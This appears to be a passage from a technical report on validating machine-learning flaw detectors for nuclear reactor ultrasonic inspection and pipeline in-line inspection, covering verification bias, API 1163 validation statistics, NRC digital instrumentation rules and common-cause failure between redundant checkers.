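How much those days could have taught them depends on how many flaws the data contained. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts are choosing between two possibilities that seem equally likely at first: the model finds 99% of flaws, or it finds only 80%. They reread everything and catch 90% of whatever the model misses. If the model's miss rate is m and the data contain k flaws, the chance that the analysts notice no miss is

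(1 − 0.9m)ᵏ

| Flaws in the data | Chance of noticing no miss if the model finds 99% | Chance if it finds 80% | Resulting confidence in the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 14% | 87% |

If the data contain no flaws, none can be missed, so the analysts learn nothing about misses from a clean record. One flaw barely changes what they should believe. Since flaws are rare, a real outage is likely to resemble the first two rows more than the third. Even if each of the two reactors at Ringhals had one inspection a year and every inspection contained one flaw, collecting the 29 flaws needed to show a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence would take nearly 15 years.

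The calculation also assumes that the analysts' second look is independent of the model. If they had already seen its flags, they may have caught fewer than 90% of its misses. Once they stop reading the unflagged data, they catch almost none of its misses, so the record stays clean whether or not the model is missing cracks. The second outage therefore provided even less evidence about misses than the first.

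The days of double-checking were still useful because analysts could check whether the software handled the plant's files correctly, whether its flag rate matched earlier trials, and how it treated doubtful but harmless signals, which are far more common than cracks. If the model ignored signals that an experienced analyst would want to examine, that would raise concern even if none turned out to be a crack.

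A plant could get better evidence by inserting virtual flaws into its recordings without telling the analysts where they are. Flaws inserted before the model screens the recordings would test it on the plant's own background noise, and flaws added to data the model didn't flag would show whether analysts still look there. The plant would need to remove the flaws before anyone made a decision about the reactor, and the results would apply only to flaws like those inserted.

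### Use in the United States

American plants have moved more cautiously. Trueflaw's *AI evaluation of ultrasonic test data successfully completed during field trials* (2022) describes the first trial at a US plant, for which the company supplied the model. EPRI and its partners ran the field trials separately from the formal inspections, and analysts' comments led to changes in the tool. The utilities Constellation Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority took part in testing.

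EPRI Journal reports that the detector supports oversight at three US plants. Its use there could also produce valuable evidence. If the contractor's analysts finish their reading before seeing the detector's flags, each outage provides a comparison like those from steam generators, and EPRI could collect the disagreements from all three plants.

EPRI is also working on machine learning to assist manual ultrasonic testing, where the operator interprets the signal while moving the probe. Manual testing produces no position-encoded recording, so investigators could not go back to the data, as they did at Palisades, to look for a crack that both the operator and the model had missed.

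According to EPRI Journal, regulators support the current uses of machine learning, which keep analysts involved. It is sensible to ask for much more evidence before full automation. At Ringhals, people still decide whether a flagged signal is a flaw, and the published results give little evidence of how well a model would make that decision alone.

### What a strong study looks like

Breast screening has produced the kind of evidence that nuclear inspection lacks. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is standard practice there. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked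 suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the control group, and its radiologists detected 29% more cancers at screening.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the readers missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided beforehand to accept a ratio of up to 1.20. The whole confidence interval was below that limit, so the trial showed that reading with AI was not appreciably worse. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

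MASAI compared ordinary patients whose mammograms were read by radiologists using AI with a randomly chosen group whose mammograms were read without it. Its main outcome included cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed. A screening model for reactor heads allows unflagged data to go unread, but MASAI doesn't support that practice because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

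The nearest equivalent to an interval cancer is a crack that is discovered later and then found in an earlier recording. Such cases are too rare to serve as the outcome of a trial. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, while a reactor head has only 60 to 80 penetrations, most of them sound. But researchers could randomly assign qualified analysts to read the same archived recordings and mock-up data with or without a model's flags. The files should include some cracks that the model misses, and stretches of sound metal long enough for the analysts to get used to finding nothing.

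## Pipeline inspection checked by excavation

A pipeline operator can check an inspection result by sending a crew to dig down to the pipe, clean it and measure the damage. Nuclear inspection mostly lacks this kind of field evidence, because a reactor owner can rarely uncover a suspected crack just to see whether an analyst read it correctly. Pipeline operators can use the measurements to test a learned model in the same way as a human analyst. But crews mostly dig where the inspection reported something, so they learn much less about the flaws it missed.

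### From signals to a list of anomalies

An in-line inspection tool travels through the pipe, usually pushed along by the oil or gas. Magnetic flux leakage tools detect places where corrosion has thinned the wall. Such a tool carries about 1,250 sensors, up from 240 in 2000, according to the US regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA, 2026). Other tools use ultrasound to detect cracks or calipers to measure dents. An odometer records the distance travelled so that a crew can find any suspected defect later.

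After the run, the vendor's analysts and software turn the signals into a list of anomalies, each with a position, a type and dimensions. The operator uses the dimensions to calculate the pressure at which the pipe would fail at each anomaly, then decides which ones to dig up.

Machine learning can do three parts of the vendor's analysis. A detection model separates possible damage from noise and ordinary welds. A classification model labels each anomaly as corrosion, a crack, a dent or a harmless fitting. A sizing model, trained on signals paired with measured depths, estimates depth. A sizing error distorts the calculated failure pressure, and a missed anomaly is left off the list. Labeling damage as a fitting can be as bad as missing it, because nobody digs up a fitting to check it.

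*The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022) describes a human analyst's mistake that preceded a spill in Maryland. An inspection tool had recorded a buckle in an oil pipeline, but in 1997 the vendor's analyst read it as a T-piece, so the operator had no reason to investigate it. The buckle failed in April 2000 and released about 140,400 gallons of fuel oil into wetlands and a river. The response and clean-up cost about $71 million.

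### What the US rules require

Two federal regulations, 49 CFR 192.493 for gas pipelines and 195.591 for hazardous liquids, require operators to follow three industry standards for in-line inspection. The main one, American Petroleum Institute (API) Standard 1163, covers the qualification of the whole inspection system. ASNT ILI-PQ covers the qualification of personnel, and NACE SP0102 covers how to plan, organise and carry out an inspection project.

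API issued a third edition of Standard 1163 in 2021, but the second edition, from 2013, remained binding after the latest general update of the rules, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025). That update, which took effect on 10 January 2026, adopted the 2017 editions of the other two standards but left API 1163 as it was. The third edition is stricter. Irth, which sells validation software, counts more than 200 "shall" statements in it (*API 1163 3rd Edition*). Operators can follow the third edition voluntarily, and much of the industry's recent guidance is written as if they do.

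API's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2013) is a standard that describes itself as "not technology specific". It requires the vendor to state how well the system performs and sets requirements for qualifying that claim, but doesn't define how to meet them. Vendors are responsible for identifying what their systems can do, and operators are ultimately responsible for confirming the results. The system includes software, so a neural network has to meet the same kind of specification as a formula or a human analyst.

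This approach judges methods by their results and lets vendors improve them without waiting for a new standard, but it leaves much about a learned model unexamined. Neither the second edition nor API's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021) lists a section on machine learning or training data in its contents, but European nuclear guidance calls for developers to describe the training data. Without that information, a pipeline operator can't tell which kinds of damage were rare in the training data. A sizing model may meet its specification because most corrosion pits are ordinary, yet badly underestimate the size of a pit with a rare shape.

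The third edition allows an operator with extensive experience of an inspection system to rely partly on that experience. According to Irth's account of the rule, the system includes the vendor's analysis practice. Retraining a model changes that practice even if the tool and its sensors stay the same, so operators need to know which version of the model analyzed their data before they rely on its past results.

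### Performance claims and levels of validation

A vendor's specification contains three main measures. Irth's *Validating ILI Performance with API 1163 and PRCI Research in CIM* gives examples of each:

| Measure | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Probability of detection | The system detects 90% of extended metal-loss anomalies at least 10% of the wall thickness deep |
| Probability of identification | The system correctly identifies 90% of isolated cracks at least 1 mm deep |
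| Sizing accuracy | Reported depth is within ±10% of wall thickness for 80% of anomalies |

In a wall 10 mm thick, the sizing claim means that if the tool reports a depth of 4 mm, the true depth should be between 3 and 5 mm about 80% of the time. The industry calls this percentage "certainty" and uses "confidence" for how strongly a sample of excavations supports it.

API 1163 has three levels of validation. At Level 1, the operator uses the vendor's specification without proving or disputing it. The second edition allows this only where the anomalies pose little risk. The third edition also allows it where there are too few anomalies for a useful sample, or where the operator knows the system well. An operator may then compare the new results with earlier excavations, an earlier inspection or a validated inspection of a similar line.

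Level 2 uses field measurements to test whether the claim is plausible. Level 3 uses them to estimate the system's actual accuracy on that run, including any tendency to overestimate or underestimate depth. Guidance for the third edition sets a minimum of six measurements for Level 2 and ten for Level 3. Irth reports that operators tend to concentrate on sizing accuracy when they validate a tool. This is understandable because depth strongly affects failure pressure, but it means detection gets less scrutiny.

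### What twenty excavations can show

Suppose a vendor claims that 80% of depths fall within tolerance, and the operator excavates 20 anomalies chosen at random from the list. If the claim is true, about four depths should fall outside tolerance. The chance that at least k do so is

Σ (20 choose j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8²⁰⁻ʲ, for j from k to 20

| Depths outside tolerance | Chance of at least this many if the claim is true |
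|---|---|
| 4 | 58.9% |
| 6 | 19.6% |
| 7 | 8.7% |
| 8 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 1.0% |

McNealy, Gao and colleagues, in *Tool performance, corrosion data drive POE approach*, explain the test in an early version of API 1163. For 95% confidence, the operator rejects the claim if, assuming it is true, the chance of finding at least as many depths outside tolerance as were found is below 5%. The operator therefore rejects the claim once eight depths are outside tolerance. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which raises the cut-off to nine. McNealy and colleagues note that the operator and vendor may need to agree on the method beforehand.

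Failing to reject the claim doesn't prove it. A system that gets only 65% of depths within tolerance would pass the one-sided test 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the system achieves at least 80%, the operator would need all 20 depths to fall within tolerance, or 21 out of 22. If one to seven of 20 depths fall outside tolerance, the results neither reject the claim nor establish it with that confidence. With the minimum of six measurements, the test is weaker still. It rejects the claim only if at least four fall outside tolerance, so a system that gets only half of depths within tolerance would pass about 66% of the time.

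The field measurement has errors of its own. ROSEN, an inspection company, explains that API 1163 counts a depth as out of tolerance only if the difference exceeds the combined tolerance of the tool and the field measurement. The usual formula is

combined tolerance = √(tool tolerance² + field tolerance²)

If the tool tolerance is 10% of wall thickness and the field tolerance is 5%, the combined tolerance is 11.2%. If the field tolerance is also 10%, the combined tolerance rises to 14.1%, so less precise fieldwork makes it easier for the tool to meet its claimed accuracy. Excavation can also alter the damage. McNealy, Gao and colleagues (2008), in *Investigate Fundamentals and Performance Improvements Of Current In-Line Inspection Technologies*, found that tool measurements of dents agreed better with pull tests, in which a tool passes through pipe with known damage, than with excavations.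 They had expected this because dents can spring partly back into shape and are hard to measure in the field. PHMSA cites a study in which field examination of cracks in excavated pipe became less accurate once the cracks were deeper than half the wall thickness.

A large number of measurements may also come from only a few places. A laser scan of one length of pipe can yield hundreds or thousands of depth measurements, all of corrosion that developed in the same soil under the same coating. McNealy and colleagues warn that such a sample may not represent the rest of the line.

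Field results suggest that vendors' claims are often optimistic. In the Pipeline Things podcast episode *Statistically Speaking... We Have a Problem* (2025), Tom Bubenik, an engineer who had helped write the standard's section on validation, described applying the third edition's tests to 100 past inspections for metal loss. The test rejected the vendor's claim outright in 40 cases, and another 13 had too few measurements. Altogether, about 60 to 65 would have needed a wider tolerance than the vendor stated. He acknowledged that the sample may lean towards difficult cases, because the inspections had come in for analysis for other reasons. But Irth also reports that only one of 21 vendors met the common specification of ±10% with 80% certainty.

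Bubenik's explanation is that vendors develop their specifications under idealised conditions. Test pipes contain neat artificial pits, while real corrosion has complicated shapes. A learned sizing model trained mainly on test pipes has the same weakness, and real excavations would make better training examples.

The third edition tells operators to reject an inspection that clearly fails, which Bubenik considers wasteful when the system has only narrowly missed its specification. An inspection accurate to ±14% is still useful if the operator allows for the larger error. This is sensible, but widening the tolerance until the same measurements just pass would make the system look better than it is. The operator should choose a tolerance with a margin for sampling error, or check the new tolerance against further excavations.

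### Why excavations reveal few misses

Pipeline excavations have what medical researchers call verification bias. In medicine, it arises when only patients who test positive go on to a definitive test. Doctors then learn how many positive results were wrong, but not how many sick patients tested negative.

Suppose one system reports 100 anomalies, of which 90 are real, and misses 10 others. Its probability of detection is 90%. A second system also reports 100 anomalies, of which 90 are real, but misses 90 others, so its probability of detection is 50%. If the operator excavates 20 reported anomalies in each pipeline, both digs should find about 18 real anomalies and two false calls. The excavations estimate

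real reports / (real reports + false calls)

whereas the probability of detection is

real reports / (real reports + misses)

The first formula doesn't include the number of misses, so excavating reported anomalies can't determine the second, however many are excavated. This problem is worst when an inspection finds nothing that needs repair. Arroyo asks in *In-line Inspection Performance Validation Pipe Experiment* how an operator can be sure of such a result on a new pipeline, since the tool may have underestimated some of the anomalies.

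The choice of which anomalies to excavate also distorts the evidence on sizing, because operators usually start with those reported as deepest. Suppose many pits actually extend 50% of the way through the wall, and the tool reports some as 60% and others as 40%. The crew excavates the overestimated pits and leaves the underestimated ones buried. The system then looks more cautious than it is, and the underestimates, which are more dangerous, go unnoticed.

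Excavations reveal some damage that the inspection missed, because crews uncover pipe around the reported anomaly as well. PHMSA requires gas operators to examine exposed pipe for further cracking when an inspection has indicated cracks. But pipe close to a reported anomaly is not a representative sample of the line. It may have poorer coating or wetter soil than the rest, and the analyst may have studied its signals more closely.

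Field evidence is therefore better at exposing poor sizing than poor detection. *Case Study* describes an ultrasonic crack tool used in two consecutive years on a pipeline prone to stress corrosion cracking. The field results suggested that the tool detected cracks reliably but tended to underestimate their depth. Direct comparison supports the finding about depth, but the finding about detection depends on how the operator chose where to dig.

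Verification bias can also affect training. If a vendor retrains a model on excavation results, those results correct its false calls and sizing errors but almost none of its misses. Retraining could then reduce false calls by making the model less likely to report faint signals, and this would look like an improvement in the next round of excavations.

### Ways to find missed flaws

Random excavation removes the bias but is very expensive. If 100 km of pipeline is made of 8,300 lengths of pipe, and 20 of them contain a serious unreported flaw, 20 random digs have only about a 5% chance of uncovering a flawed one. A 95% chance would take more than 1,100 digs. PHMSA cites an industry estimate that avoiding 572 excavations a year would save $85.8 million, or $150,000 each. At that price, 1,100 digs would cost about $165 million.

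A learned model allows a cheaper version because it scores every stretch of pipe. The vendor could group the unreported stretches by score and dig at random within each group, with more digs where the score fell just short of the threshold. Weighting each group's results by its size would give an estimate for the whole line. This would work well for faint or ambiguous flaws but would help little with a flaw that the model confidently scored as sound steel, because stretches with such scores make up nearly all the pipe and would receive few digs.

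Repeat inspections cost less than large excavation programmes and can reveal an anomaly that one run missed. If two systems make independent errors and all their reports are real, the overlap between their lists also gives an estimate of the total number of anomalies:

total ≈ (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

With 80 anomalies on one list, 90 on the other and 72 on both, the estimated total is 100. Together the lists contain 98 different anomalies, so about two remain unreported. But if the same frozen model is used to analyze two similar runs, it will tend to miss the same flaws twice, which makes the overlap large and the estimate of missed flaws too low.

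Two inspection tools are more likely to make independent errors if they use different technologies. A crack that barely disturbs a magnetic field may reflect sound well. PHMSA reports that operators can now combine magnetic and acoustic tools to assess corrosion that preferentially attacks a weld seam, which they once thought in-line inspection couldn't reliably detect. A dig prompted by one tool's report can also test the other tool. When a caliper finds a dent, for example, the crew that excavates it can check whether the magnetic tool correctly reported any metal loss inside it. McNealy and colleagues (2008) found that two systems detected 87% of dents with metal loss, but the 95% interval ran from 70% to 96% because the sample was small.

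A pressure test checks the pipe independently of the inspection's list. The operator raises the pressure above its normal limit, usually with water in the pipe, and the pipe fails at any flaw that can't withstand it. If the pipe holds, engineers can calculate the largest crack that could have survived. This limits how dangerous a missed flaw could have been on the day of the test, whatever software read the inspection data. The test interrupts service and doesn't measure the remaining flaws, which may keep growing.

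Failures provide the most direct evidence of missed or misread flaws, but only after the damage is done. Cuervo and McQueen report that from 2010 to 2020, more than 30% of the US pipelines involved in spills had at least one in-line inspection that had collected data at the failure point. This figure can't be treated as a miss rate, because some flaws may have appeared after the inspection, others may have been of a kind the tool couldn't detect, and operators may have known about others and judged them safe. Investigators need the original signals to tell these cases apart, so vendors should keep the raw data as well as the list of anomalies. Vendors should also run any new model on the data from past failures before using it.

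### Predicting corrosion where no tool has been

Some pipelines are too narrow, too sharply bent or otherwise unsuitable for an in-line tool. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Locating Metal Loss Through Analytical Processes* (2025) describes machine-learning models for places where inspection data are unavailable. The models use 28 pipeline parameters to predict whether metal loss is present and how deep it is. The article reports high accuracy.

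Such a model estimates what usually happens to pipes in similar circumstances. It doesn't inspect the pipe, as an in-line tool does by measuring a signal from a particular stretch of steel, so it can't respond to an isolated scratch in the coating that nobody has recorded. It could still help an operator decide where to dig first or which line to adapt for a tool. The operator would also have to dig at some locations where the model predicts no corrosion, because otherwise the evidence for the model would have the same verification bias.

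### What regulators have said

PHMSA's main recent statement on machine learning is in the background to its July 2026 proposed rule on pipeline repairs. PHMSA writes that advances in data processing and machine learning allow real-time analysis of tool results, improve the interpretation of complex signals and speed up decisions. The proposal's summary lists no requirement specific to machine learning.

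The proposal would nevertheless make the accuracy of these systems more important. It would base more repair deadlines on the failure pressure ratio, which is the predicted failure pressure divided by the maximum operating pressure. Corrosion and cracks would need an immediate response at a ratio of 1.1 or below. The threshold for corrosion on hazardous liquid lines is now 1.0, so the change would add a margin. For gas lines, PHMSA would raise the crack depth that requires an immediate response from 50% to 70% of the wall thickness.

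A pipeline might have a maximum permitted pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch and an anomaly with a predicted failure pressure of 1,100. If the actual failure pressure could be 10% lower than predicted, the pipe might fail at 990, just below the permitted maximum. PHMSA had earlier worried that tool error could eliminate the whole margin. It now proposes that a subject matter expert carry out each analysis and account for uncertainties, including tool tolerance and the probability of detection.

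That protection depends on using the right tolerance. PHMSA says current magnetic tools can size corrosion to within 10% of wall thickness with 80% certainty, a standard that many of the inspections in Bubenik's study failed to meet. An operator who adds 10% when the true figure is 15% will set some deadlines too late. The expert also can't analyse an anomaly that the vendor's model left off the list. PHMSA could address both problems by requiring operators to use tolerances they have confirmed in the field and to report how they looked for missed anomalies. The comment period closed on 8 September 2026.

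In Britain, UKOPA's *Verification of Features Identified by In-line Inspection* (2025) advises pipeline operators on which anomalies to check. In Canada, CSA Group's *Metal loss inline inspection tool validation guidance* (2022) sets out a procedure for accepting an inspection run. Both are industry guidance and don't state a regulator's position on machine learning.

The Canadian Energy Regulator has examined a simpler kind of automated screening, the formulas API published for deciding which dents needed detailed analysis. According to PHMSA, the regulator found that the formulas could underestimate a dent's severity and classify a dangerous dent as harmless. API withdrew the table of formulas and warned that dents assessed with them might need to be reassessed. Operators can rerun a corrected formula on their old inspection data. They could trace a similar error in a learned model only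 if the vendor had kept the raw signals and a copy of every model version used to analyze them.

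## Nuclear digital instrumentation rules and failures shared by two checkers

The same neural network could analyze ultrasonic recordings on an analyst's computer or monitor live signals from a running reactor. A US plant must follow the inspection code for the first use, and may also have to follow the rules for instrumentation and control for the second. Those rules cover the sensors, logic and displays that operators use to run and protect the plant, and they address the risk that one defect may defeat two safeguards at once. Inspectors face the same risk when a person checks a model's work or one model checks another's, because the benefit of the second check depends on how often both miss the same flaw.

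### When instrumentation rules apply

In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) reason that AI must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control because it runs on a digital platform. Taken literally, this reasoning would cover even an analyst's laptop, but they add that the exact requirements depend on what the system does and how important it is to safety.

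An offline inspection tool reads a finished recording and sends no signal to the plant. Analysts can rerun the tool, ask a colleague or rescan the part before the reactor restarts. The utility Constellation has used AI offline to sort maintenance records. In the NRC's *Am I a Robot?* (2022), the transcript of a conference session, Gene Kelly of Constellation says that each site produces 5,000 to 6,000 reports of problems a year, almost 99% of them minor. The software flags reports that may describe an important equipment failure, and people decide whether they do. Kelly reported no misratings in two years. Engineers also monitored their own plant systems day to day, so they could notice a failure that the software overlooked.

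A live monitor leaves people less time to catch errors. If it only suggests when to service a pump, a wrong answer may do little harm. If operators rely on its alarm during an accident, they may have only minutes to notice an error. If it shuts down the reactor by itself, nobody reviews the decision first.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff who review digital systems, sets out three levels of safety significance. The system that shuts down the reactor belongs in the highest. A chiller that cools the control room ranks lower, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary. The lowest level is for equipment that contributes little to safety and can't directly affect the reactor's power or its barriers against radiation.

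When one system connects to a more important one, reviewers use the methods suited to the more important one, so an advisory monitor may face strict review because of what it connects to. A one-way hardware data link removes one concern, since the monitor can't send anything back.

An offline detector avoids these rules because of its role, not because its errors are harmless.

### What the rules demand of safety software

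Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. It covers safety-related work from design to repair, including inspection, so it can also apply to offline tools. One criterion requires qualified people and procedures for nondestructive testing. Others require plant owners to control designs, document tests, correct faults, and have someone other than the original designer check the designs.

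Standard 603 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers safety systems as a whole. It requires that redundant channels be independent and that no single failure prevent the protective action. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers in those systems, including software verification, change control and communication between channels.

The NRC's regulations refer to the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, although the IEEE has since published newer editions. Some plants follow an older standard under their licences. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.152 accepts the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, with exceptions. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the NRC's proposed 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. If the NRC completes it, applicants will need to check these references again.

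A neural network can meet many of these demands. Developers can record the origin of every training example, freeze and number each version, and have a separate team test it on hidden data. A plant can run one copy in each safety channel, with separate hardware and power. A typical network also performs the same arithmetic on every input, so engineers can predict how long it will take to respond.

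Traceable requirements are harder. In conventional safety software, engineers follow each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code, then to a test. But nobody can point to the parameters in a network that carry out the requirement to find cracks running around a tube. Developers can trace the requirement to training examples and test results instead. This proves that somebody considered it, but not that the network learned the right lesson from the examples. (Aviation's approach to learned systems relies heavily on records of this kind.)

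The requirement for predictable behaviour is also hard for a network to meet. A network always gives the same answer for the same image, but engineers can't work out from its parameters how it will respond to an unfamiliar one. Nobody could have predicted from the Oak Ridge network's parameters that it would fail when the beam angle changed.

Under the NRC's position, an applicant may rule out a shared software defect by testing alone only if the tests cover "every possible combination of inputs", every sequence of them and every path through the program. A neural network that inspects images can't meet this requirement, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. If the network does the same arithmetic each time, it has only one path, so testing every path is easy but reveals almost nothing. The NRC acknowledges that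 few digital systems of any kind are simple enough to test completely. With ordinary code, engineers can partly compensate by reading it.

None of this bars a network from a safety system, because an applicant could protect the plant against the network's errors in another way, such as a simple shutdown circuit that works without it. The protection has to suit the kind of error. The NRC gives the example of a watchdog timer, independent of the software, that puts equipment into a safe state. Such a timer can detect that a computer has stopped, but not that a network has given a wrong answer on time.

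### The NRC's review of its rules for AI

In June 2023, the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis. The review covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC published the results in October 2024. The NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient" but says some areas may need clarification.

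Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that 71 guides have potential gaps. Some imply that a person will carry out an action, and others describe test programmes that might leave out an AI component. The institute recommended guidance on data quality, fail-safe design, the testing of computations and predictions, and tests that cover rare events. Tests for rare events matter most to inspection, where the rare events are cracks. "Generally sufficient" means only that the NRC can apply its rules to AI, and a neural network might still not satisfy them.

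An NRC working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. It rated new regulations among the least desirable, along with changing nothing and relying on professional societies' AI standards. The review had found that those standards didn't readily address the gaps. The group recommended that each technical area write the kind of guidance that suits its own uses. Writing guidance should be quicker than making a rule, but different NRC branches could ask for different evidence about similar models.

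In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper asks developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own, and to manage the system throughout its life. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) describes the paper as setting principles, not specific regulatory steps.

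Newer work deals with particular uses. The NRC is developing a framework with French and German organisations for AI that processes text, and the American part covers classifying event reports. That would help regulators learn from incidents but wouldn't help them qualify a crack detector. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through a case of AI monitoring a plant in real time, and it has published a report on the results, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

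Some of this material now appears under the name "super intelligence", or SI. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with this term because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technologies.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats two or more safeguards at once. Reactors have redundant safety channels so that if a part breaks in one, the others can still act. Redundancy works well against random breakages but not against a defect in a program that every channel runs. For example, four copies of a neural network with fixed weights could have separate wiring and power and still misread the same signal at the same moment.

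US regulators asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures of this kind as early as 1969. For digital systems, the NRC considers that ordinary design analysis can't predict how often they will happen, so applicants must examine what would follow if one did. The current policy, which the Commission approved in May 2023, has four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough diversity among them, to withstand a shared digital failure. The effort should match the risk.
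2. The applicant analyses each possible failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-based method or both.
3. The applicant shows that the failure is preventable, that the plant can limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. If the risk is significant and other measures are inadequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection, which is one unlikely to fail for the same reason.
4. The control room must have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the design is equally safe without them.

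The diverse means can be an operator's action or equipment of a lower safety grade, provided it is reliable and works in time. An inspection equivalent would be to look for boric acid deposits on the outside of a reactor head. This check doesn't depend on the ultrasonic recording, but it can reveal only a crack that already leaks.

The NRC also sets conditions for applicants who rely on diversity within one digital system. The diverse parts must not share resources, such as memory or power supplies, or engineering tools whose failure could affect both. For two crack detectors, the things not to share would similarly include training recordings, flaw labels, virtual-flaw software and the program that prepares the images. Two networks with different designs could both fail if the same faulty program prepared their images. The Oak Ridge network, for example, failed on images that had not been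 cropped.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Some engineers hoped to get diversity by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, any given pair of versions fails together once in a million uses.

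In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

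The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written by students at different universities also failed together.

The shared mistakes came from difficulties in the problem itself. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, some programmers checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected two or more programs.

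Adding a second program still prevented most of the first one's failures. Based on the published failure counts, one program chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million, and two chosen at random failed together about 13 times in a million. That is more than 30 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, which is about 0.4 in a million.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one problem and might not extend to others. The programs were also short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the one with the most experience in this kind of programming made some of the same mistakes as the others. Critics argued that better development practices could restore independence. Knight and Leveson later replied that this was a conjecture that needed its own evidence. The question has become practical again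 because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why this happens. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that developers might write that would fail on a particular input x. This measures the input's difficulty. If two developers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

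P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty from one input to another. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the developers never communicate.

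In the experiment with 27 programs, the squared average accounts for only about 0.5 of the 13 joint failures per million, and the variance accounts for the rest.

### Two detectors that each miss 5% of flaws

For inspection, θ(x) is the chance that a detector misses flaw x. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of all flaws. If every flaw is equally difficult, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose instead that all the misses fall on the hardest tenth of flaws, where each detector misses half. Each still misses 5% overall, but both now miss

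0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

The formula gives the same answer, since the squared average is 0.25% and the variance is 2.25%. The table also includes a case between these two.

| Misses among the hardest tenth | Misses among other flaws | Both detectors miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 32% | 2% | 1.06% | 79% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 50% |

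These cases would look the same in a trial that reported only each detector's overall performance. The worst case is more severe than the last row. If both detectors always missed the same 5% of flaws, the second would find nothing that the first had missed.

Shared misses do the most harm when the second reader is there to catch the first one's errors. When a model instead screens the data and an analyst reads only what it flags, a flaw gets through if either of them misses it. Two readers who each miss 5% of flaws then find 90.25% of them if their errors are independent. If the misses fall on the hardest tenth, as in the last row, they find 92.5%, because the analyst would have missed some of the flaws the model screens out. A plant therefore can't use one figure for the overlap between two readers to judge every way of combining them.

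### Training on the same flaws

Two models trained on the same recordings are likely to have difficulty detecting the same flaws. If a type of crack is rare in the data, both models will have few examples to learn from, and both will learn from any wrong labels. Changing the network's design may remove some shared errors, but it can't add examples of a type of crack that is missing from the data.

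Shared training adds a further source of dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) analyses this dependence for programs that developers debug with the same tests. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two programs fail independently on any given input. This is generally no longer true after debugging with the same tests, because a gap in the tests leaves the same faults in both programs. The chance that both fail on a given input rises by the variance in how well different sets of tests would have removed the fault.

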